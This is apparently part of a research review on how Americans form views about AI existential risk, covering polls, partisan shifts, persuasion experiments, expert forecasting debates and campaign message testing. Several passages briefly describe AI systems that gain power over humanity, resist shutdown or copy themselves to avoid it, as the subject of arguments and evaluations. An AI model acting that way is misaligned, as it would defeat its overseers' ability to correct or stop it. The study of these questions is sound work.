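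Existing comparisons of messengers tend to change the message too. *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that favours making AI companies liable for harm. The survey asked voters about statements by several public figures, and they agreed more strongly with Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with the AI investor Marc Andreessen. They may trust a pope more than an investor, or they may have preferred what the Pope said. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment with the same limitation, in which AI experts read a randomly chosen passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner or a Wired journalist. Random assignment lets researchers compare the four passages, but because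 each made a different point, they cannot separate an author's reputation from the argument.

### When experts disagree in public

Experts influence which dangers people think about. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* cites a 2019 argument by Neri and Cozman that experts' public statements can draw attention to threats, such as existential risk, that may be prominent more because experts discuss them than because of actual incidents. If people are concerned because of what some experts say, they should become less concerned when other experts disagree.

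Research on climate change gives some support to this idea. When experimenters tell people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, people raise their estimates of how many scientists agree and become slightly more convinced themselves. People who campaign about the risk of extinction from AI have no comparable figure to quote, because AI researchers' estimates of the danger differ widely.

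The way journalists present a disagreement can also distort it. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler gave people the number of economists on each side of several questions. Participants who also read a comment from one economist on each side found it harder to tell which questions economists nearly all agreed on and which divided them, even though they had seen the numbers. A television debate between one researcher who expects catastrophe and one who dismisses the idea could similarly lead viewers to think the field is split into two equal camps, when many researchers think a catastrophe is unlikely but possible.

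The closest evidence about AI comes from 2023 polls about an open letter calling for a pause on some AI research. In three versions of a YouGov question, 58% to 61% of Americans supported a pause. Rethink Priorities told its respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed, and found 51% support. It suspected that its more neutral wording explained the difference. But one of YouGov's versions also included an opposing view, and 60% of people who saw that version still supported a pause. Differences in the samples or answer options may therefore explain the lower support in the Rethink Priorities poll. Neither explanation is certain, because the pollsters did not randomly assign people to the two surveys.

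Learning that experts disagree should affect people differently depending on what they already believe. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, at least half of the AI researchers put the risk of extinction at 5% or higher. Hearing this gives someone who thought extinction impossible a reason to worry more, and someone who thought it almost certain a reason to worry less. People campaigning to increase worry therefore have a reason to tell only the first person.

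### What can people infer when a company leader warns them?

Some of the people who know most about the newest AI systems also sell them, and most Americans do not trust the leaders of AI companies. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 45% trusted these leaders not at all, 29% "not so much", 21% some and 3% a lot. The 2023 poll for AIPI covered a narrower question and found that 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI.

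A warning from a leader people distrust can still be worth something, because people usually pay attention when someone says something that could hurt the speaker's own business. How much they should learn from the warning depends on how likely the leader would have been to give it if there were no danger. Ana, from the earlier example, thinks there is a 10% chance that people will lose control of advanced AI, or odds of 1 to 9. She hears the head of an AI company say that the danger is real. Suppose such a leader would say this half the time if the danger were real. If warnings only drive customers away, a leader who saw no danger might say it 10% of the time. The warning is then five times as likely if the danger is real, so Ana's odds become 5 to 9, a probability of about 36%.

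But warnings may also help the company by advertising the product's power, impressing investors, or encouraging rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Those benefits might lead a leader who saw no danger to give the warning 40% of the time. If so, the warning is only 1.25 times as likely when the danger is real, and Ana's estimate should be about 12%. Nobody outside the company knows which figure is closer to the truth, so two reasonable people can learn very different amounts from the same speech.

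A warning is more convincing when the speaker gives something up to make it. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic before issuing his, whereas the executives who signed the CAIS statement kept theirs. By October 2026 some leaders of AI companies were going further than signing a statement and calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, as Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) mentions. Each company would lose less from a slowdown that applied to all of them than from stopping alone, so the call is weaker evidence of concern than a unilateral halt would be. Even a warning that required a sacrifice shows only that the speaker believes it, and sincere people with inside knowledge can still be wrong about the future.

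These leaders can mean what they say and still go on building the systems, though some people conclude otherwise. A leader may believe that rivals will build dangerous AI anyway and that it is safer in more careful hands. But this reasoning also justifies the leader's own business, so listeners have good reason to want someone independent to check it.

Distrust can itself make people more worried. Someone who thinks an executive is reckless may fear AI more because that executive is in charge of it, whatever he says about the risks. According to CBS News, Americans think companies encourage the use of AI for reasons ranging from making everyday tasks easier to replacing human workers altogether.

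### How the parties came apart

For several years, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. The table shows the share of each party, including independents who lean towards it, who told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | about 45% |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% |
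| 2026 | 56% | 49% |

The Democratic figures up to 2025, and the Republican ones for 2023 and 2025, come from Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). The Republican figure for 2021 is approximate, calculated from the gap of about 15 points reported in Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). The 2026 results come from Roser, who cites Pew's September report on a June survey. Roser also notes that Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs".

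By late September the gap between the parties looked wider on some questions. In the YouGov poll mentioned earlier, Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) reports that in May 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. In July YouGov found 68% and 56%. In AP-NORC's September survey, according to Fortune, the shares were about three-quarters and about half. The gap may have grown over the summer, but the surveys used different samples and wording.

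Events do not explain the split well, because members of both parties hear about them. From 2021 to 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, concern rose by about 15 points among Democrats and by nearly as much among Republicans, as one would expect if both were reacting to the same news. From 2023 to 2026, it rose another ten points among Democrats and fell ten among Republicans. An event can still divide people who care about different things. In AP-NORC's survey, Democrats were more likely to want the government to limit environmental harm from AI, while Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competing with China. News about data centers might therefore worry Democrats more, but that does not explain why Republicans became less concerned.

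The Trump administration's policy fits the timing better. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) recounts how Republican leaders twice failed to pass a measure to stop states from regulating AI. President Trump then ordered officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* argues that Trump's actions clarified where each political group stood on AI.

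Views of the government changed more than views of AI companies. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. The share who doubted that companies would develop and use AI responsibly rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans. These changes cancelled out, so the national figure for companies stayed at 59%.

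A Democrat can respond to this policy without hearing a warning from a Democratic politician, because anyone who thinks AI needs strict rules has a reason to worry more when the government opposes such rules. Anderson and Bishop report that in the spring of 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively and 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and a third trusted the EU.

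Most Republicans do not oppose AI regulation, as they would if they simply followed their president. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes a 2026 survey in which 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats said the government had done too little about AI. Republicans were the most trusting group in Gallup's 2026 survey on AI, but trust also fell most among them, from 41% to 35% in a year. By contrast, the Washington Times (2026) reports a poll in which 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year.

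Republicans have also been getting contradictory cues. In 2025, 99 senators voted against a ban on state AI laws, Tech Brew reports. Hawley is among the party's critics of the industry. Zaller argues that voters follow their party less closely when its leaders disagree. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which draws on case studies and a survey of legislators, found broad support among legislators of both parties for early AI policy, even for more controversial kinds of regulation. It attributes this partly to the lack of established party positions.

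The administration's policy is therefore the best explanation for the growing concern among Democrats, and party loyalty probably accounts for some of the decline among Republicans. The two are hard to separate, because a president's policy is also a cue to his supporters. Concern among Republicans could also have fallen without anyone changing their mind about AI, if some voters who were worried about it stopped calling themselves Republicans. Pew could check this by following the same people from year to year.

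An experiment could isolate the effect of party cues. In two experiments, Ma and Miles (2025) described an invented free trade agreement to Americans and randomly varied which parties supported it. People were significantly less likely to support the agreement if their own party opposed it or the other party supported it. There seems to be no comparable experiment on AI regulation. Researchers could describe the same AI safety law to everyone and tell random groups that Trump, Democratic leaders, both or neither supported it. They could then ask what the law would do, to check whether people who followed a cue had also understood it.

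## Do people change their minds when they hear the arguments?

An elite cue gives people a conclusion without the reasoning behind it. Since 2022, several researchers have tested whether people change their estimates of the danger when given some of that reasoning, either directly or in news stories. The estimates usually rose by a few percentage points. But forecasters who argued about the danger for eight weeks hardly changed theirs, and when estimates rise a few points after people read a short text, the argument in it may have caused little of the rise.

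### Asking the same people before and after

The easiest way to measure whether people change their minds is to ask them a question, give them something to read or watch, and ask again. Alexia Georgiadis did this in the study described in the Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*, using news items such as a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's fears of AI. The Observatory repeated the study with newer items in April 2023. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* used short written arguments instead of news. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave one group a "Doomsday" packet of articles about catastrophic risks. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at Soares's Harvard talk.

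| Study | Who took part | What they read or heard | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, first study | 500 Americans and Dutch people on Prolific | One news article or video | Chance of extinction from AI within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3% |
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | 350 Americans on Prolific | One of seven news items | Same estimate rose by about 4 to 11 points, depending on the item |
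| AI Impacts, main poll | About 500 Americans | One short argument | Chance of extinction or substantial disempowerment rose by about 1.3 points |
| Kestin and Soares, March 2026 | 89 people at a public talk | About an hour of talk, debate and questions | Chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9% |
| Hou and colleagues, 2026 | 97 Americans on Prolific | Excerpts from three articles | More negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing |

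In all five studies, participants answered both sets of questions in a single session, so the results don't show how long the changes lasted. None of the studies had a comparison group that read nothing about AI.

Georgiadis counted a news item as effective for anyone whose estimate rose and ineffective for everyone else. Almost any article would look effective for some people under that rule, because people often give a different guess when asked again. In AI Impacts' main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate and 15% lowered it.

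Her other main measure had a similar weakness. She asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction, showed them an item about AI, and asked for the list again. On average, 40% of them then added AI or moved it up the list. People who have just watched a video about AI and extinction will have AI in mind, so it is more surprising that most of them did neither. The result is also specific to its time. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, many more people now name AI unprompted, so a repeat of the study would reach fewer people who were hearing the idea for the first time.

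One reader of the summary objected to measuring success by how many more people were frightened. The Observatory replied that people can handle such emotions and have a right to know about the danger. That is a good reason to tell them, but a higher estimate of the risk is not evidence that they understood more.

### Who moved at the Harvard talk

At the Harvard event, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might be easier to align with human values because developers train them on human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

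Most of the 89 people who answered both surveys (61%) chose the same probability range each time. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 went up. The average change depended heavily on how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

| Previous familiarity | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
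| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect this if people were learning, since an argument contains more new information for someone who hasn't heard it before. But newcomers may also be the easiest to sway with a confident delivery. The experts' result depends on two people who lowered their estimates. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the talk, when people who were surprised by it might have been more inclined to say they had known only a little.

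Chance doesn't explain the overall rise well. Kestin and Soares calculate that a split of 29 up and 6 down is 3,734 times as likely if people tended to go up as it is if each person who changed was equally likely to go either way. But either a good argument or a wish to agree with the speaker would produce that split. The size of the rise is less certain than its direction, because people chose from seven ranges. Someone who went from 59% to 61% would move from the "40–60%" range to the "60–80%" range, which counts as a rise of 20 points.

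The people who chose to come were also unusually worried already, with a median estimate of about 50% before Soares spoke. About 180 people attended, so half of the audience is missing from the results. The study would not show how the general public would react even if it had a control group and Soares had not helped write it.

### What happened when people saw both sides

AI Impacts describes its survey as small and "scrappy", with no careful error checking. It surveyed about 570 people in four rounds. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the chance again.

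AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out the arguments step by step. In one, people build AI systems that pursue goals on their own but fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare. The systems are competent enough to gain power, so they gain control of the future and shape it in ways that are bad for humans. One counterargument is that it is unclear whether AI will tend to have bad goals.

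In the first round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people whose answers it reports, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. Many of those who lowered it said they had found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments, and estimates rose slightly overall.

The first result is stronger than the second, although it comes from far fewer people. If everyone who changed was equally likely to go up or down, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur in about one in 80 surveys, and a split as uneven as 20% to 15% among 500 people in about one in 15. But AI Impacts compared different rounds rather than randomly assigning who saw the counterarguments, so the people or other details of the survey may also have differed.

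If the counterarguments did cause the fall, a small rise after reading one side is of little use to a campaigner, since people will eventually hear the other side. The Harvard audience's estimates rose even though it heard counterarguments too. One difference is that Soares was there to answer them, while in AI Impacts' first round the counterarguments came last and nobody replied. A reader of the report suggested printing a response under each counterargument, which might reverse the result again or might only help people understand the argument better. Researchers could also vary the order to see whether people just follow whichever side they hear last.

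AI Impacts included a fake argument as a control. It introduced the text as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the text was only about how AI might contribute substantially to music production. Two of the real arguments did worse than the fake one at raising people's estimates of the risk, and participants rated only two more compelling than it. So at least some participants were responding to something other than the reasoning. They may have skimmed the text, or assumed it argued that AI was dangerous because it was introduced that way.

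How people entered their answers also affected their estimates. They changed their estimates more often with a slider than with a text box or buttons, probably because it is hard to hit the same point on a slider twice. Their initial estimates were much lower with buttons, perhaps because options such as "under 1%" made a low answer seem normal. Differences like these can easily be larger than a rise of 1.3 points.

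### Experiments with random groups

The largest experiments on this subject are the three in Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, with 10,800 people. They tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and also measured its effect on views of the existential risk itself. Hoes and Gilardi showed one random group five headlines about catastrophic risks, each with an opening passage, and showed a control group no headlines. People who saw the headlines rated AI as more capable of causing existential risks, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points (about 6% of the scale's range) in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the effect was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range, and was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of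 things they tested.

The headlines therefore had a real but small effect on average. They were existing headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, not arguments, so a reader could learn from them that people were worried without learning why. Hoes and Gilardi noticed another problem with their first experiment. Its question about what AI was "capable" of might have mixed up how likely a disaster was with how bad it would be, so they asked about the two separately in the later experiments.

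Hou and colleagues gave people more to read and tested whether they had read it. Of the 100 people given the Doomsday packet, 97 got at least seven of nine comprehension questions right. There was overwhelming evidence that they then viewed AI's effect on society more negatively. The result was about 147,000 times as likely if the packet had changed people's views as if it had not. There was also strong evidence that they became less confident in safety testing, but the evidence on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive.

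This may be because Hou and colleagues repeated the same question about society but used different statements about loss of control before and after the packet, which makes a change in views on loss of control harder to detect. Another possibility is that the packet mostly made people feel worse about AI in general. That would fit the Clearer Thinking survey, in which people who worried more about one danger tended to worry more about all of them.

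The study mainly tested whether it matters if a text describes AI in human terms, for instance by saying that models "think". Such wording made little or no difference among the other 718 people, who read neutral articles about AI. Hou and colleagues conclude that a text's substance may matter more than this kind of wording, at least over a single session.

Specialists were harder to persuade. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field tested 111 AI experts with the four passages described earlier, using the Wired one as a baseline because it did not mention extinction. The readings did not significantly change their views, but with fewer than 30 people in each group, the study could have detected only a large effect. The experts did not already know all the arguments, since most had at best heard the name of instrumental convergence, the argument that an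 AI with almost any aim has a reason to resist shutdown. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with such concepts. Field takes this as a reason to teach the concepts first, but the cause could run the other way, because people who find a subject unconvincing don't usually read much about it.

A plain forecast can also fail to change people's minds. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, ScienceBlog reports. They told three randomly chosen groups that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people told that this was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than people told that it was decades away. Menon calls these beliefs "stubborn". People know a good deal about their own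 jobs and may already have had a settled view of how replaceable they are. Few have a settled view of the probability of human extinction, which may be why a news clip can change their view of it by seven points.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Half were sceptics, made up of nine "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, and two specialists. The other half were specialists concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and people in the wider effective altruism community had recommended them. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

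In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times as high at the end. Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they had done so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

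The Institute found moderate evidence that misunderstanding did not explain the disagreement between the two groups. Each could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought AI was about 90% likely to outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

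The concerned participants and the sceptics disagreed about how fast AI would change the world and how to reason about it. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, and said they would respond more to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

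So the groups looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would bring their views closer together. The Institute calls these questions cruxes. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The Institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

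That figure is an average over both possible answers, and a single answer could move someone much further. The Institute gives the example of a concerned participant whose estimate is 25% and who finds a question with a one-in-five chance of a reassuring answer. That answer would lower the estimate to 6.2%, while the other would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by how likely each answer is, the two estimates average 25%. This must hold for anyone who reasons consistently, since someone who expects the evidence to worry them more should be more worried now.

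Neither side in the project persuaded the other, but the project informed people fairly well, because both sides understood arguments they rejected. The gap between their views did not necessarily matter for policy. One participant classed as a sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance.

The Institute had recruited people because they disagreed, and most had presumably thought about the question for years, so they were about the least likely people to change their minds. Their obstinacy is not unusual among experts. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on similar projects in other fields, where about 34% of the scholars said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

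### What a change in someone's estimate can mean

Suppose Ana puts the chance of losing control of advanced AI at 10%, then reads an article and says 20%. She may have learned something from it, such as how training could give an AI system aims its developers did not want. If so, she should be able to say which part of the article changed her mind, and a poor argument for the same conclusion should have moved her less. AI Impacts' result with the music argument is a reason not to take this for granted.

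She may instead have deferred to the author. In the Observatory's 2023 surveys, items from outlets that more participants trusted tended to raise awareness more. The two Fox News items raised it least, and only 55% to 62% of their audiences trusted the channel, compared with more than 80% for The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time. But each group had only 50 people, and the items differed in content as well as source. The Fox video, for example, covered the White House's response to concerns about AI and didn't really argue for a position.

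Deferring to experts can also lower a person's estimate of the risk. The least effective of AI Impacts' arguments was that experts put a substantial probability on extinction, with 5% as the example. Participants' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, so many people who trusted the experts had to lower theirs. The argument's poor result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that participants rejected expert opinion.

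A third possibility is that Ana guessed what the researcher hoped to hear. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had 100 people read one of four short texts about catastrophic risks and then asked how the reading had affected their concern. Of these, 79% said it had increased. He had not asked about their concern beforehand, had no control group, and had recruited 20 of the participants from his friends and family. The wording of the question also implies that the reading should have had an effect. The maker of a chatbot that explains AI risk uses a similar measure, a ten-point scale ending in "completely changed my mind". In the comments on *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, he says he worries about who chooses to answer, and finds it suspicious that a few AI safety researchers gave high scores, since they presumably agreed already.

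The danger may also just be fresh in Ana's mind. People tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily picture it, and the effect can fade once they go back to thinking about other things. None of the before-and-after studies waited long enough to find out whether it did. Georgiadis mentions earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, but she did not test whether hers did.

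Finally, Ana may mean something different by the number. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* illustrates this with a six-sided die. One face has a star, two do not, and nobody knows about the other three. Ana could reasonably say she is one-in-six confident that a star will come up, because she knows of only one star. If she were asked whether a star *could* come up, she could say four in six, counting the three unknown faces. An article that vividly describes how AI might kill everyone could lead her to answer the second kind of question instead of the first, and her estimate would rise even though she had learned nothing new about how likely that outcome is.

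### A study that could tell these apart

A researcher could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to texts that differ in one respect at a time, and questioning them again much later. The table illustrates this with invented results, which give the average rise in the estimated chance of extinction, in percentage points.

| What the group reads | Same day | Two months later |
|---|---|---|
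| An article about travel | 0 | 0 |
| A note that people are debating whether AI could cause extinction | 3 | 0 |
| A list of experts who think it could, without their reasons | 6 | 2 |
| A poor argument that it could, with no author named | 4 | 0 |
| A good argument that it could, with no author named | 9 | 5 |
| The good argument, then the best objections and replies to them | 7 | 5 |

In this example, the note adds three points that later disappear, so they reflect the issue being briefly on people's minds. The experts' names add another three points on the day, which reflects deference, and part of that increase lasts. The good argument adds five points more than the poor one, and this difference is the best measure of how far people respond to reasoning. It remains after two months and after people hear the objections. If the real figures for the two arguments were the same, the researcher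 would have to conclude that people were not following the argument.

Experiments on other subjects already use parts of this design. *DeliberationBench* (2026) had people discuss policy with a chatbot, while a control group chatted to it about travel. The control group also used the chatbot because many of the policies concerned AI chatbots, and simply talking to one might change people's views about them. *Just the Facts* (2026) compared a three-round conversation about conspiracy theories with a single tailored message and with a chat about something unrelated, such as firefighters. It also asked participants beforehand whether they had heard the counterarguments. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* varied whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. The conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people thought they were talking to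 a human, which suggests that the effect did not depend on special trust in machines. The same method would work for AI risk, with one argument attributed to a professor, a company executive or nobody in particular.

The study would also need to account for participants who answer to please the researcher. The researcher could record people's first estimates a few weeks early, in a survey on many subjects, so that they would not connect it with the article. The researcher could then tell half of each group that some researchers expect the article to make people more worried, and the other half that some expect it to make them less worried. Any difference between the two halves' answers would show roughly how much participants were trying to please.

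The researcher should measure more than the estimate. Participants could explain the argument in their own words, say which step they find weakest, and judge whether it applies to a case the text did not mention. Someone who does all this well and still answers 1% has understood the argument, as the sceptical forecasters did. The researcher could also give participants a real decision, such as whether to sign a petition. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) points out that effects on what people say don't always match effects on what they do.

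If individual changes typically vary by about 15 points, a researcher needs around 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. The six groups in the table would need about 2,400 people, plus extra to allow for those who don't return after two months.

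## Does it matter which danger or emotion a message leads with?

A campaigner with thirty seconds of a stranger's attention has to decide which danger to mention first. Opening with chatbots that harm children or with human extinction frames AI risk, because either choice stresses one part of it and leaves out the rest. People who want tighter control of AI have long disagreed about where to start, because they disagree about what works and what is honest.

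### The dispute over leading with extinction

Some campaigners whose main fear is extinction think their message should lead with other concerns. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that they have to "take side roads to get to the destination". The article gives the example of a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, and a data center is going up behind the local school. Nobody knows what his teenager does on ChatGPT, and an older child wants to leave college to work in construction. They all have reasons other than extinction to want AI companies restrained.

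Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues turn this idea into a plan in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Campaigners would first raise public concern about jobs and children, then direct that pressure towards rules such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which could also help prevent a catastrophe. Their precedent is environmentalism, in which separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into one cause. They concede that the plan could stall once politicians passed a shallow measure such as an age limit for chatbots.

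Other people want to start with present harms because they think those harms matter more. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in which *Nature*'s editors called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks". On this view, a woman whose face appears in deepfake pornography needs help now, whether or not anyone builds superintelligence.

Nate Soares argues the opposite in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He thinks listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who seems ashamed of worrying about extinction teaches them that the worry is shameful. He thinks timidity also hurt SB 1047, a California bill that, by his account, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. In his view, politicians expected anyone who believed that everybody might die to ask for more than a report, so they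 concluded that the bill was really about something else, such as protecting established companies from competition. Someone who helped draft the bill told Soares that it failed because it was slightly too controversial, and Soares admits that its defeat fits both explanations.

Which danger to lead with depends partly on what a campaigner wants people to support. A rule that companies must report serious incidents makes sense to someone worried about fraud, child safety or extinction. The worldwide halt that MIRI wants could delay new medicines and reduce people's income, and a worry about deepfakes gives hardly anyone a good reason to accept those losses. A campaign for a halt therefore has to explain the risk of extinction at some point, though campaigners who want only testing and reporting may never need to.

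### Is it honest to campaign on a lesser worry?

Suppose a campaigner who is deeply worried about human extinction from AI organises a petition about chatbots and children. Critics could call this dishonest, since she is using parents' fears to build support for a goal she has not told them about. She may later cite their signatures in favour of a policy they would have refused to endorse.

Her defenders could reply that people often support the same law for different reasons. A doctor may want a tobacco tax because it saves lives and a finance minister because it raises money, and neither is deceiving the other. The harm to children is also real, and she can sincerely care about them even if she worries more about extinction.

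The reply works only if the policy addresses the worry she used to promote it. Parents get what they signed for if the petition asks companies to test chatbots for child safety before releasing them, but a ban on training larger models wouldn't change the chatbot their children already use. She should also tell them what else she hopes to achieve, since some might object to it. Trippenbach and colleagues have published their plan, but the parents it is meant to reach are unlikely to read the paper.

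Data centers are a harder case because misleading messages about them can still persuade people. Abel Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, found in an online experiment that negative messages about AI's energy use raised support for regulating it and lowered support for subsidies. It made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. The blogger Andy Masley, who is very worried about advanced AI, argues that many popular claims about data centers' environmental impact are badly misleading. He says people in AI safety should not repeat these claims and, as far as he knows, don't.

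Masley also thinks borrowing this cause could backfire. Voters might see a ban on data centers as the toughest possible AI policy, and feel that a politician who backs one has dealt with the issue. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by about five to ten hours, even if nobody built the blocked centers elsewhere. He adds that people who believe AI is a wasteful gimmick are less likely to consider that it might become dangerously capable. Masley calls these opinions "not-super-confident", and nobody has tested his prediction about voters.

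### What the Seismic test measured

The plan to start with jobs and children rests partly on a message test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran on October 20–21, 2025. They recruited 1,063 Americans through online panels and weighted the answers by age, education, 2024 vote and other traits. They tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages. For each question, respondents had to choose which message would make them most likely to act and which would make them least likely to, where acting meant things like signing a petition or contacting a representative.

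| Theme | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent across its three messages |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest, with most appeal to Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | More often chosen as worst, but did best with people aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often chosen as worst, mainly because of one message |
| Existential risk | Lowest score overall, and worst or second-worst in most groups |

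"Mobilise" here means people said a message would move them more than the others on the screen. Nobody in the test signed a petition or called a politician. People are often wrong about what would move them, and a worker worried about her job may think she *ought* to find the jobs message the most compelling.

The scores show the order of the messages and how far one is ahead of another, but not how many people each would lead to act. Suppose 20% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs, 19% after reading about children, 18% about weapons and 17% about extinction. If everyone ranked the messages in that order, extinction would always come last, although it would bring in nearly as many signatures as jobs. The scores would be the same if the figures were 20%, 15%, 10% and zero, because they depend only on which messages people pick as best and worst.

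Each theme had only three messages, so a single sentence can change a theme's score. One message, about an AI therapist that left its user unsure what was real, lowered the average for mental health. Without it, people would have chosen that theme as best and worst about equally often. Better-written messages about extinction might also have scored higher, but they are unlikely to have come first, because the theme did poorly among nearly all groups.

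Two of the researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. The others work at Blue State, a communications agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They say the public needs mobilising, and the test supports a strategy they already favoured. But they also report that people in their focus groups who cared deeply about jobs rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. So jobs, the highest-scoring theme, may lead people to retrain rather than act politically.

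A stronger test would show each person one message, chosen at random, and count how many people then took a real action. Such a test doesn't have to cost much. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, budgeted about $13,000 for recruiting participants when it sought funding for message experiments in the United States and Britain.

### When the danger seemed less hypothetical

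Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why talk of extinction might fail. Reminders of death make people defensive, most people underestimate exponential growth, and nobody has personal experience of an AI takeover. They say they inferred these reasons from research on other subjects and have not tested them on AI.

They also discuss an obvious counterexample. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, seems to have affected both public opinion and policy, although it was about the end of civilisation. They answer that viewers had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If that explains the film's effect, a warning about losing control of AI should become more persuasive once people can connect it with something that has happened.

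The message-testing firm Engagious saw signs of this in the summer of 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to record their reactions to a script. In the first round, in late July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. People on both sides then found the catastrophic risks plausible, and many were horrified.

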